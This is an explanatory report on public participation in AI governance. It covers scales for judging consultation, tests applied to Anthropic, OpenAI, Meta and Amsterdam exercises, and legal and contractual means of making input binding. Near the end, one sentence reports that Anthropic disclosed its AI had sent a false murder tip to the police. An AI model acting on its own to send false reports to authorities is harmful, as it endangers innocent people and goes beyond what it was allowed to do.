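Organisers can avoid much of the disappointment by telling participants which decisions are still open. IEAI (2025), a research institute in Munich that studied another participation exercise in Amsterdam, concluded that participation needs clear objectives for people's expectations to match what can happen. Organisers should also check that each decision is still open in practice. Suppose a panel wants the assistant to hand over 12% of its conversations instead of 8%. An engineer can change the setting in a minute, but the city would have 50% more cases to review and would need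 extra caseworkers. If the panel reports on Friday and the assistant is due to launch on Monday, the city could follow the panel's advice only by postponing the launch until it had hired them.

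## How can symbolic consultation be recognised?

Anyone who has a project's dates can spot a consultation that came too late. Other symbolic consultations are harder to recognise. A city could convene claimants a year before the benefits assistant launches, brief them well, pay them and then file their report unread. To an outsider, the sessions would look much like those of a panel that rewrote the rules. Researchers have proposed two scales for judging such exercises, one in 1969 and one in 2025. Both measure how much power participants have, which is close to, but not exactly, what an outsider needs to know.

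### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of public involvement in planning by how much power they give citizens. The examples here apply its eight rungs to the benefits assistant.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What the city would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Put claimants on a committee so that its publicity can say they back the assistant |
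| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Run workshops to cure claimants of their distrust of AI |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Post a leaflet that offers no way to reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Survey claimants or hold a public meeting, and promise nothing |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Give two handpicked claimants seats on an advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate the rules with claimants, who can hold out for changes |
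| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Give claimants most of the seats on the board that approves the rules |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Let a claimants' organisation run the assistant |

Arnstein called participation that doesn't redistribute power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. She illustrated this with a French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "They profit".

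Some participatory AI projects still fall on the bottom rungs of Arnstein's ladder. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which is what Arnstein meant by "therapy".

The main criticism of the ladder is that it treats more power as better and measures little else. A claimants' organisation that ran the assistant would be on the top rung even if its members were badly informed or ignored claimants who spoke another language. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on the ladder but denies that handing a project over to participants is always the right goal. It also considers why the organiser wants participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form. Arnstein herself called the ladder a simplification. According to the American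 Planning Association's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, her article lists objections to citizen control but ends up in favour of pursuing it.

The ladder is also poor at detecting symbolic consultation. In the extracts in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein calls consultation on its own a "sham" because it gives citizens no assurance that anyone will take their ideas into account. But an institution may still act on those ideas without having promised to. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise on Smart Check, which puts it on the fourth or fifth rung, yet the city removed age from the model after the council objected.

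The name of a consultation method does not show how much power it gives participants. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) places the methods that people in AI companies mentioned on a ladder of participation, with surveys at the bottom, co-design in the middle and citizens' juries at the top. But a jury belongs at the top only if it has the authority to make the decision.

### The Democracy Levels

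In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a newer scale designed for AI. It was partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which the car takes over one task after another from the driver. On their scale, a democratic process takes over tasks from the company or agency that would otherwise decide alone.

| Level | What moves a process up to it | With the benefits assistant |
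|---|---|---|
| L0 | Starting point | Officials write the rules alone |
| L1 | Participants inform the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and officials interpret them as they wish |
| L2 | Participants specify the decision | The panel's finished rules take effect unless the city amends or vetoes them by a process or criteria it set beforehand |
| L3 | The result binds | The city can't veto the rules, though it can show that one is infeasible |
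| L4 | An agreed event starts the process | A change of model automatically triggers a new binding panel |
| L5 | Citizens also govern the process | Citizens' bodies decide when and how to hold such panels, and check one another |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. The city might let a panel specify the assistant's tone (L2) while keeping the choice of supplier at L0.

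Ovadya and colleagues give three main reasons for moving up. Democratic processes can make the use of power legitimate, spread power in a way that respects people as equals, and draw on knowledge that a small group lacks. They also argue that sharing some decisions is in companies' own interest, because it would harm them less than a forced reorganisation or a collapse in public trust. They think the case is strongest when a decision burdens other people, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. A claimant who needs food aid can't switch to another benefits office, so decisions about the assistant meet at least the second condition.

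They don't want every decision at the top level. Binding a city to the conclusions of an uninformed or unrepresentative panel could do harm, so before granting more power they would check the quality of the process, the city's ability to carry out the result, and the public's trust. Power alone isn't enough. For example, they put the rulings on individual posts by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts, at L4, but the board wasn't designed to be representative.

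Although two of its authors worked at Meta, the framework places Meta's forums on AI at L1, along with Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic could have reached L2 by deciding in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or refuse the public's principles.

L1 is a very wide category, though, covering both a panel whose advice the city follows on every point and one whose report nobody opens. Almost everything companies and agencies have done so far falls into L1, so an outsider can recognise symbolic consultation only by looking for differences within it.

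### What studies of practice found

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that described participatory design of an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Every project let people influence the user interface. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope or purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision threshold. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

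None of the projects let people rule out AI. This partly reflects how the reviewers chose papers, because a project in which residents talked the researchers out of using AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. In interviews, though, researchers and practitioners also said that people could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it would. They blamed deadlines, budgets and managers' targets, and one said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

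Projects also tended to involve the people who use a system's output more often than the people it is used to assess. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) found "decision users" (such as caseworkers in a benefits office) among the participants in 24 papers and "decision subjects" (such as benefits claimants) in 14.

Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and three outside experts about public participation in commercial AI companies. They concluded that it gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. No one was clearly responsible for running it, and companies saw a commercial risk in publishing their methods. When interviewees described consulting outsiders, they usually meant experts. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

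Groves and colleagues interviewed only twelve people, too few to represent the industry, and they acknowledge that some major laboratories were missing. Their interviews also predate the large company exercises of late 2023. An article on the OECD's AI site, *stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, reports that every major AI laboratory now runs some kind of public consultation. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purpose, remit and outcomes of deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned.

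More consultation doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that governments limit deliberation before anyone has selected the participants or experts, because the exercise has to fit the politics of the moment. In the outlet's own view, private firms complicate this further. Peter and Devlin object that both STELA and Collective Constitutional AI were only consultative. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, find that pressure to build general-purpose models tends to reduce participation to consultation. They also describe exceptions, including a food donation service whose stakeholders helped design a model that allocated food better than the old method.

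*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that 85 of them (65%) involved people in defining the problem, but only nine involved them in developing the model. In Delgado and colleagues' earlier count, 10% of projects let people shape scope or purpose. The difference between the two percentages doesn't show that practice improved, because the newer catalogue admits a project only if its documents show a way for people to influence decisions, which excludes most symbolic consultation. It also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, and its searches were mainly in English and German.

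George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* describes research on three open government consultations on AI, which drew 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Most submissions came from academics, companies and policy insiders, and the governments had almost no process for telling people what had become of their comments.

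### Participation as cover and as free labour

Some critics think participation can do harm. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. As Peter and Devlin summarise their argument, a show of inclusion can hide low-paid or unpaid work by communities that have no real say in the design. Sloane and colleagues distinguish three things people call participation: work, consultation and justice. A developer that relies on people to label data, for example, can describe their work as community involvement.

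Bondre, writing for the Munich institute IEAI, gives the examples of data labelling and content moderation, often done by underpaid workers in the Global South. Peter and Devlin cite research showing that annotators tend to put what they believe the client expects ahead of their own views, so labelling may not reveal what the workers think.

Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful about participation. They distinguish three purposes for it, according to Groves and colleagues: making an algorithm perform better, improving how it is built, and exploring together what people want. Their cases include language models for African languages and Māori. They concede that a community might help to build a product that later harms it. Better speech recognition for a minority language, for example, could serve its speakers or help someone monitor their calls.

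The complaints about cover and about labour need different remedies. Fair pay addresses the complaint about labour but doesn't give participants any influence, so a well-paid panel can still be symbolic, while an unpaid advisory council can have real influence. The same task can also serve as data labelling or consultation. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise ranked answers, much as paid data labellers do, but OpenAI used some of their judgements to edit a published rule.

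Accusing an organisation of participation-washing also implies a motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. In Groves and colleagues' interviews, most practitioners said they felt responsible for avoiding token participation, but some still did too little because they lacked time or support. Asking what participants' input could change is more useful than asking about motive.

### Five tests

Delgado and colleagues quote Birhane and colleagues as saying that no consensus exists on minimum standards for judging participation. The failures in these studies suggest five questions.

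- Was the question still open? The organiser must have been able and willing to choose differently, which is also the first of the Gunning principles. The best evidence is the dates of budgets, contracts and draft decisions.
- Could participants change the remit? In the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, nobody involved participants early on in deliberating about the process or their role in it. Some scholars call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only choose among an organiser's options. An outsider can look for a subject that participants added, and for instructions telling facilitators what to discourage.
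- Did a named decision-maker have to answer? Somebody with power over the system should owe participants a reply by a set date, with reasons for each refusal. Democracy Technologies notes that public bodies usually agree beforehand how they will follow up, though often they only promise to "consider" the recommendations.
- Can an outsider trace a change to the input? Mushkani would have every project record at what stage people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision.
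- Did participants check how the organiser translated their words? *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) describes go-betweens who struggle to fit people's contributions into the rigid data formats that machine learning requires. Participants should see the final rule, and preferably some answers that follow it, rather than only a summary of what they said.

Counting accepted recommendations is not enough to trace what a consultation changed. Suppose the city announces that it has adopted 12 of its panel's 20 recommendations. If ten of those 12 were in the project plan before the panel met, the panel may have changed only two things. The city could prevent this confusion by publishing its draft rules before the first session and marking the source of every later change.

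The tests carry different weight, so adding up the passes would be a mistake. A consultation was symbolic if the question was closed, even if the organiser replied politely to every point. If an outsider can trace a change to the consultation, it was not symbolic, at least on the decision that changed. The absence of a change proves less, because an organiser may consider a proposal seriously and have good reasons to refuse it. The tests on remit, reply and translation show how easily the organiser could have avoided being influenced. An organiser that sets the question, owes nobody an answer and interprets the results alone can ignore the public unnoticed.

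### The tests applied to four exercises

| Test | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise | Meta's forums | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the question open? | Yes for the research model; unclear how far for Claude | Yes for defaults; less so for rules with more authority | Unknown | Yes for the variables; apparently not for whether to score claimants |
| Could participants change the remit? | Partly: they chose subjects, but moderators removed some | Barely: they could add criteria but not prompts | No | No: they asked the city to stop, and it kept its goal |
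| Did a named decision-maker have to answer? | No preset process for accepting or refusing principles | Unknown, though OpenAI explained some refusals | No in 2023; unknown for later forums | Unknown |
| Can an outsider trace a change? | Yes: one principle for Claude | Yes: the wording on political content | No: Meta claims changes but gives too little detail | Yes: the removal of age |
| Did participants check the translation? | No sign of it | No | Unknown | Unknown |

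An "unknown" differs from a "no" because the company or city may hold records that would answer the question. But an organiser that wants credit for listening can publish those records, so the longer an answer remains "unknown", the less benefit of the doubt the organiser deserves.

Outsiders can trace a change to Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI but not to Meta's forums, so the two get different results on these tests, although Ovadya and colleagues put them on the same level. Meta's forums may have had as much influence, or more. They had the best sampling and the only control groups of the four exercises, so good methods don't guarantee that outsiders can trace a consultation's influence.

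The consultation on Smart Check was apparently symbolic on whether to score applicants, but not on which data to use. Calling the whole consultation "symbolic" or "meaningful" would hide this difference.

None of the four is confirmed to have passed the translation test, although it is probably the easiest to meet, since showing participants the final wording requires no transfer of power.

### The case for advice and pilots

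An exercise can be non-binding without being symbolic. Advisers often influence decisions they cannot dictate, and a body that must answer for the result needs to be able to weigh things the panel did not consider. Binding power also doesn't guarantee influence over anything important. If the city gave a panel the final say over the colour of the chat window, the exercise would reach L3 but change nothing that matters to a claimant.

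The Oversight Board has both binding and advisory powers. Meta has pledged to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can also ask the board for recommendations that it is free to reject. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta drew criticism for rejecting the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister. Public recommendations like this one put some pressure on a decision-maker even when they are rejected, because everyone can see the rejection and ask why.

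There is a good argument for pilots too. Ovadya and colleagues think that early, imperfect exercises build the knowledge organisations need for better ones, and warn that taking on too much at once can backfire. Democracy Technologies argues that Meta's 2023 forum could not be expected to meet every standard of good practice while the company was still experimenting. The observer found faults that only a trial would have revealed. For example, many participants didn't realise they could end their 45-second turns early, so the groups often sat in silence.

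But an organiser can't call its exercises pilots indefinitely. The 2023 forum was Meta's third, and the company has held or joined at least three more since. An exercise is a real pilot if the organiser says beforehand what it wants to learn and fixes the faults in the next round. For instance, Huang and colleagues suggested showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, and OpenAI built its exercise two years later around examples. Meta's promise to disclose more about how it uses its forums would be a similar improvement if it leads to records that outsiders can check.

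A pilot can also be symbolic without being dishonest. If the city tells residents that it is only testing a method and won't use their answers, they can decide whether taking part is worth their time. The city does harm when it lets them believe they are shaping the assistant. Some practitioners who spoke to Delgado and colleagues defended limited participation as better than none. It often is, but not if the organiser later cites the exercise as evidence that claimants approved.

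### How people react when they don't get their way

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision they opposed "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a way to strengthen it in an experiment with 181 online workers. The experiment concerned work policies, such as raising the minimum wage, considering race and gender in hiring, and giving priority to domestic workers.

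The researchers randomly varied whether participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views, and whether they explored a display that placed people along a scale of support for each policy. Users of the display could open other people's profiles and hear them describe, in their own voices, experiences related to the policy. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

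People who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust and felt they understood others better. They did not consistently become more curious about people who disagreed or more willing to engage with them, perhaps because the display also made divisions more visible.

This evidence is about people who lost a vote, which is different from being ignored because their votes were still counted. If the city files a panel's report unread, it ignores every member, including those who won the vote. Researchers could measure the effect of being ignored by giving three groups the same unwelcome decision. They would ask the first group nothing, ask the second for its views and reply with reasons, and ask the third for its views and never mention them again. If the third group trusted the city less than the first, symbolic consultation would be worse for trust than none.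 Amsterdam's Participation Council stopped engaging with Smart Check after the city went ahead against its advice, which hints at such an effect, but this is a single case with no comparison group.

A high satisfaction score from participants is weak evidence that anyone used the public's input. The display made decisions seem more legitimate without changing any of them, and an organiser could use something similar to win acceptance for a choice it had already made.

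## What would oblige developers and public bodies to act on the result?

A city that promises only to "consider" a panel's report can keep that promise by having an official read it. The panel can expect more only if the city would lose something by ignoring the report. The table lists five ways to arrange this, from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What it requires for the benefits assistant | What follows if nobody complies |
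|---|---|---|
| Published response | A reply to every recommendation, with reasons | Bad publicity |
| Public record | A link from each contribution to the change it led to, and a test of that change | Outsiders can show what is missing |
| Contract conditions | A supplier that follows the panel's rules and passes its tests | The city can withhold payment or leave |
| Community body with a say over launch | Test results within limits that the body has set | The launch waits |
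| Approval or veto | A vote in favour before the city buys or uses the system | A court can stop the system |

### Published responses

A duty to respond requires a reasoned reply. Since 2019, for example, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for those it rejects. A useful reply about the benefits assistant would name the new rule, the date it takes effect and the manager responsible, whereas "We share the panel's concern about evictions" would not commit the city to any action.

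Even an unusually strong promise can fail. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. Members later gave the government's handling of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The press covered their complaints, but the members had no way to make anyone act.

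Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* draw a similar lesson from digital participation in Singapore and under the Obama administration. Online platforms can attract plenty of engagement without giving people influence, unless an institution has committed to using what they contribute.

### The Participation Ledger

A published reply is easier to check if there is a record behind it. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that links what people contributed to what changed. The paper's main example is an image generator that helps residents discuss designs for a waterfront promenade:

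1. Participants notice that the images leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator records the prompt and their reasons as a "contribution", along with the terms on consent, privacy, payment and reuse.
2. Developers change the prompt template and add a guardrail, so that images must show ramps and continuous paths. Their entry has to cite the contribution.
3. The developers link the change to a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that participants wrote.
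4. An evaluator runs the test on the first version of the model. It passes, and the tool goes live.
5. The developers update the model, and the new version fails the same test.
6. A steward, often a community organisation with authority to act for the contributors, issues a "Capability Voucher". This pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the model passes again.
7. The people who contributed the test receive a "Participation Credit", which the organisation can convert into payment.

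The last three steps are the most valuable because a panel's report describes the system its members saw, and a supplier may replace the model a month later. In the ledger, the members' concern becomes a test that someone reruns on every new version.

The ledger also makes it hard to change old entries unnoticed, because each entry can carry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, which will no longer match if the earlier entry is edited. Developers might still record a change without the complaint that prompted it, or cite only the contributions that suit them. Mushkani would let stewards co-sign changes to reduce this, but acknowledges that a link records what developers claim about their reasons and does not prove the claim.

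Nobody has yet tried the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani has checked that software can store and validate sample entries, and has compared the requirements with the public documents of four urban AI projects. None of the four fully documented how contributions led to changes, and only one documented its payment terms. These projects took participation seriously, and Mushkani had worked on three of them, so most organisations probably keep worse records.

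Keeping such a record carries risks. If a claimant reports a bad answer about eviction, the entry shows that she was facing eviction. Pseudonyms and restricted access would protect her but leave outside auditors less to check. Credits could encourage people to submit poor tests for the money, so the paper suggests giving them only for tests that stay in use and affect results.

### Contract and procurement conditions

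A voucher works only inside what Mushkani calls the "adoption boundary". A city can pause its own assistant, but it can't make Anthropic or OpenAI change the underlying model. A contract gives the city somewhat more influence. The paper suggests clauses that would require a supplier to deliver its ledger entries with each release, let others reproduce its tests, and add new tests after an incident. Mushkani's thesis also proposes clauses on auditors' access, updates, and when a system must expire or be recommissioned.

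The clauses work only if breaking them costs the supplier more than keeping them. Suppose rerunning the panel's tests after an update costs €3,000, and the fine for skipping them is €10,000. If the city notices one missed test in five, the expected fine is €2,000, and the supplier saves money by skipping them. The city could raise the fine, but it would do better to release each payment only when the results arrive, because it would then notice every missed test.

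The panel isn't a party to the contract, so it still relies on the city to enforce the terms. Officials who are behind schedule may agree with the supplier to waive a test, and no claimant could normally sue over that. The city can reduce the risk by publishing the clauses and giving the panel, or its successor, the right to refuse a waiver.

Small cities also have little bargaining power. A developer with hundreds of millions of users won't keep an old model running for one benefits office. It may agree to give 60 days' notice of a change, which is enough time to run the tests and switch the assistant off if it fails them. Several cities that buy together could ask for more.

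### A paid body that sets the launch limits

A contract gives the city the power to refuse a bad system, but the city may not want to use it. A standing community body could hold part of that power. Twelve people, mostly claimants, might set limits on how often the assistant may raise false hopes or fail to hand over to a person when someone mentions eviction. The assistant would launch only if tests showed that it stayed within those limits. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to stop Smart Check, but it never had the power to set conditions for its launch.

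The body has to set the details of the test before anyone sees the results, or the limit may mean very little. Suppose it wants to block an assistant that raises false hopes in 1% of its answers. If it requires 300 test conversations without a failure, that assistant would pass only about 5% of the time, but a much better one, with a failure rate of 0.2%, would pass only 55% of the time. If it instead requires 1,000 conversations and allows up to four failures, the first assistant would pass about 3% of the time and the second about 95%.

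The body should also limit the number of retests and require a real change to the assistant between them. If the city can repeat the 300-conversation test until the assistant passes, the bad assistant has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Members should be paid partly out of fairness and partly because, as Mushkani points out, unpaid participation favours people with time and money. Paying twelve members €150 a day each for ten days a year would cost €18,000, or 9% of a contract worth €200,000 a year. The agency must make sure the fee doesn't reduce any benefits a member receives. It should also pay members the same whatever they decide, and let someone else appoint them.

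### Approval powers over police surveillance

The closest working example of an approval power comes from American policing. Santa Clara County in California passed the first law of this kind in 2016, and more than 20 US cities and counties have since adopted versions of it. Before the police can acquire surveillance technology, they must usually publish a report on its effects and a policy for its use. The elected council then votes in public on whether to approve the technology, and the police report back every year. Residents can speak at the hearing, but they don't vote. New York City's 2020 law is weaker because it requires disclosure without a vote.

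San Diego's experience shows why cities want these laws. In 2016 its council approved "smart" streetlights to save energy. The lights had cameras, which the police later used in investigations. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020. The city adopted an approval law in 2022. A year later, the council approved a new network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, although the city's privacy advisory board had recommended against it.

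The San Diego case also seems typical of what these laws achieve. They bring purchases into the open and give opponents a date and a document to respond to. Oakland sends proposals to a privacy commission of residents before the council votes, so the council gets advice from someone other than the police. In 2019 San Francisco passed its approval law together with a ban on facial recognition by city departments. But elected councils usually want to support their police, and they approve proposals with conditions far more often than they refuse them.

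Voters can also weaken a legislature's power to protect the public from surveillance. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year without a policy approved by the city's legislature.

The effect of these laws on police behaviour is hard to measure. If a police chief drops a purchase because a hearing would be embarrassing, no vote takes place and often nobody outside the department knows. Cities that pass such laws may also have been more cautious to begin with, in which case a simple comparison with other cities would exaggerate the effect.

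A city applying this idea to AI systems would need a different definition of what the law covers, because police surveillance laws wouldn't normally include the benefits assistant. A new function can also matter more than the original purchase, so the law could require another vote if the city gives the assistant a memory, connects it to case files or lets it change payments, but not for every update, because voting that often would soon become a formality.

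### What existing law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The organisation then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

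That article doesn't oblige anyone to consult the people affected. The Act mentions them only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law but doesn't create duties. It says organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups. The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote participation in design.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which would push it back to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as assessing benefit claims. The duty may never apply to an assistant that only explains benefit rules, because the high-risk category covers systems that assess people's eligibility for benefits or help to grant, reduce or reclaim them.

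The GDPR goes a little further. When an organisation has to assess a risky use of personal data, it must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". EU data protection authorities advise organisations to document their reasons if they don't seek these views or if they act against them. That comes close to a duty to respond, but "where appropriate" lets the organisation decide whether to consult in the first place. English law, as the Gunning cases show, mostly regulates how public bodies consult once they have a duty to.

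None of this obliges an AI company to ask the public about the rules in its specification or to follow the answers. Companies that have run forums did so by choice.

### The public's place in the agreements of late 2026

The most important US agreements on AI in 2026 were also voluntary. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". The companies are to have four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws.

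Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which draws on other press reports, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. The authority's enforcement powers were still undecided.

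Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI governance in private. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The companies modeled their planned authority on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Austin points out that FINRA works because a federal agency, the SEC, oversees it. The planned authority would have no equivalent oversight.

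The comparison with FINRA also supports her case. FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it, and the SEC publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment. A body that fully copied FINRA would therefore include both outside governors and public comment. However, outside governors are usually professionals, and few resemble a claimant.

Companies can also face government pressure under a voluntary system. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder tip to the police, the White House told companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". The government can evidently impose duties quickly when it wants to, but it has shown less interest in requiring companies to consult the public.

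Canada has had a similar argument. In an October 2026 open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, AI by All asks for permanent seats for civil society, Indigenous peoples and communities seeking equity. Organised groups would fill those seats and could bargain and follow up year after year, whereas a lottery would reach people who belong to no organisation.

### Proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI

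The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to go much further. She first made the case in June 2023, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang (Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). The plan in Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, has three stages:

- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and must never do. Within months, several models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution", with regional differences left visible.
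- Participants would deliberate online with one another, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore accepts that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative public and that the models may lean towards particular values. An investigation by *The Economist* found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society in a large international survey. She would still begin with this stage because AI is developing quickly and the companies can already reach many people. She cites Anthropic's 2025 project, in which an AI interviewed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week.

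The plan is weakest on who would have to obey it. Landemore compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it damage their reputations. She adds that countries or companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research, computing power or chips. Those penalties would have real force, but somebody would first have to agree to impose them. Otherwise, a company could run the first stage on its own platform, praise the result and continue as before. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded ten teams, and she complains that it never grew to match the company's reach.

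Tang's account of Taiwan is more encouraging. In March 2024, when Tang was digital minister, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers about online fraud, including advertisements with deepfakes of famous people. A lottery selected 447 volunteers, who deliberated online in small groups and favoured stricter duties for platforms. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July, and Tang says that such advertisements later fell by more than 90%. The participants had influence, but the ministry wanted to act and hardly anyone defends fraud. A panel that asked a government to abandon a system it had already paid for would be a harder test.

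The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect local assemblies with international bodies, published a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. The summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for making public participation part of the "architecture" of AI governance. That would give citizens a regular way to join the discussion but no power over the outcome.

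Organisers could also use existing assemblies. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) is a body that would pay other assemblies to take up AI questions. It could, for instance, ask a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that a global assembly was being set up by March 2025, but its initial focus was the climate.

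### Would binding power put decisions in the wrong hands?

The objection that citizens don't understand AI systems is more serious when their advice is binding, because officials can't ignore bad advice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* answers this objection by separating four tasks. Under the post's proposal, assemblies would decide questions about values and acceptable risk, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists, who can work fast and handle sensitive information, would diagnose technical incidents. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set in advance.

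It is sensible for the panel to write the rules in advance and review how they were used, while staff act in emergencies. Suppose a benefits assistant starts giving out last year's rent limits on a Friday night. Engineers find the cause, and a manager switches the assistant off under a rule the panel wrote months earlier. The panel later asks why nobody noticed the error for six hours. This arrangement can fail if officials call every awkward decision an emergency, so emergency powers should expire after, say, two weeks unless the panel or the council renews them.

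Technical questions and questions of value are also harder to separate than they look. Austin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Engineers can estimate how many bad things a safeguard would prevent, but deciding how many to accept is the kind of judgement the post would give to an assembly, and Altman has no special expertise in it.

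### Would it slow everything down?

A typical citizens' jury takes about 17 weeks, including preparation. No company will wait that long to correct a chatbot's tone, and requiring it to do so would be foolish. A panel can instead set rules and tests once a year and let engineers release any version that passes. Only a change outside the agreed limits, such as giving the assistant access to payments, would then have to wait for public deliberation.

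DemNext's *AI governance* defends some delay as intentional, because deliberation slows decisions "just enough" for them to gain legitimacy and take account of safety. In a Japanese television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and should receive the computing power that would otherwise go to the least understood systems. This is better than delaying everything, but somebody still has to decide which uses are known to be safe.

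### Would cautious developers lose to their rivals?

Competition is the main argument against binding limits on AI companies. A company that waits for an assembly may lose users to one that doesn't, and the US government fears losing its lead in AI to China. A city faces little of this pressure, since claimants can't take their applications to another benefits office.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) reply that the race resembles a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. None of them prefers the hare, but they settle for it when they stop trusting the others.

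A small loss of confidence in each rival can be enough to end the hunt. Suppose, for illustration, that a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 2. A hunter should stay if the chance that everyone else stays is above 50%. With five others, each 90% likely to stay, that chance is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%, so the hunter should stay. If each is 85% likely to stay, it falls to 44%, and the hunter should leave.

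Landemore and Tang ask for verification and a witness whom every side can believe. They doubt that evaluators who work for the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and states.

The argument depends on the values in the example. If a company would gain 5 by racing while the others held back, it would race even if it trusted them completely, and a witness could only record that it had. Some companies and governments may see AI that way. An assembly also can't inspect a data centre, so it would rely on technical evaluators for its facts. It could make a slowdown more acceptable to the public, but it probably couldn't sustain one without inspections and penalties.

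### What should majorities be unable to change?

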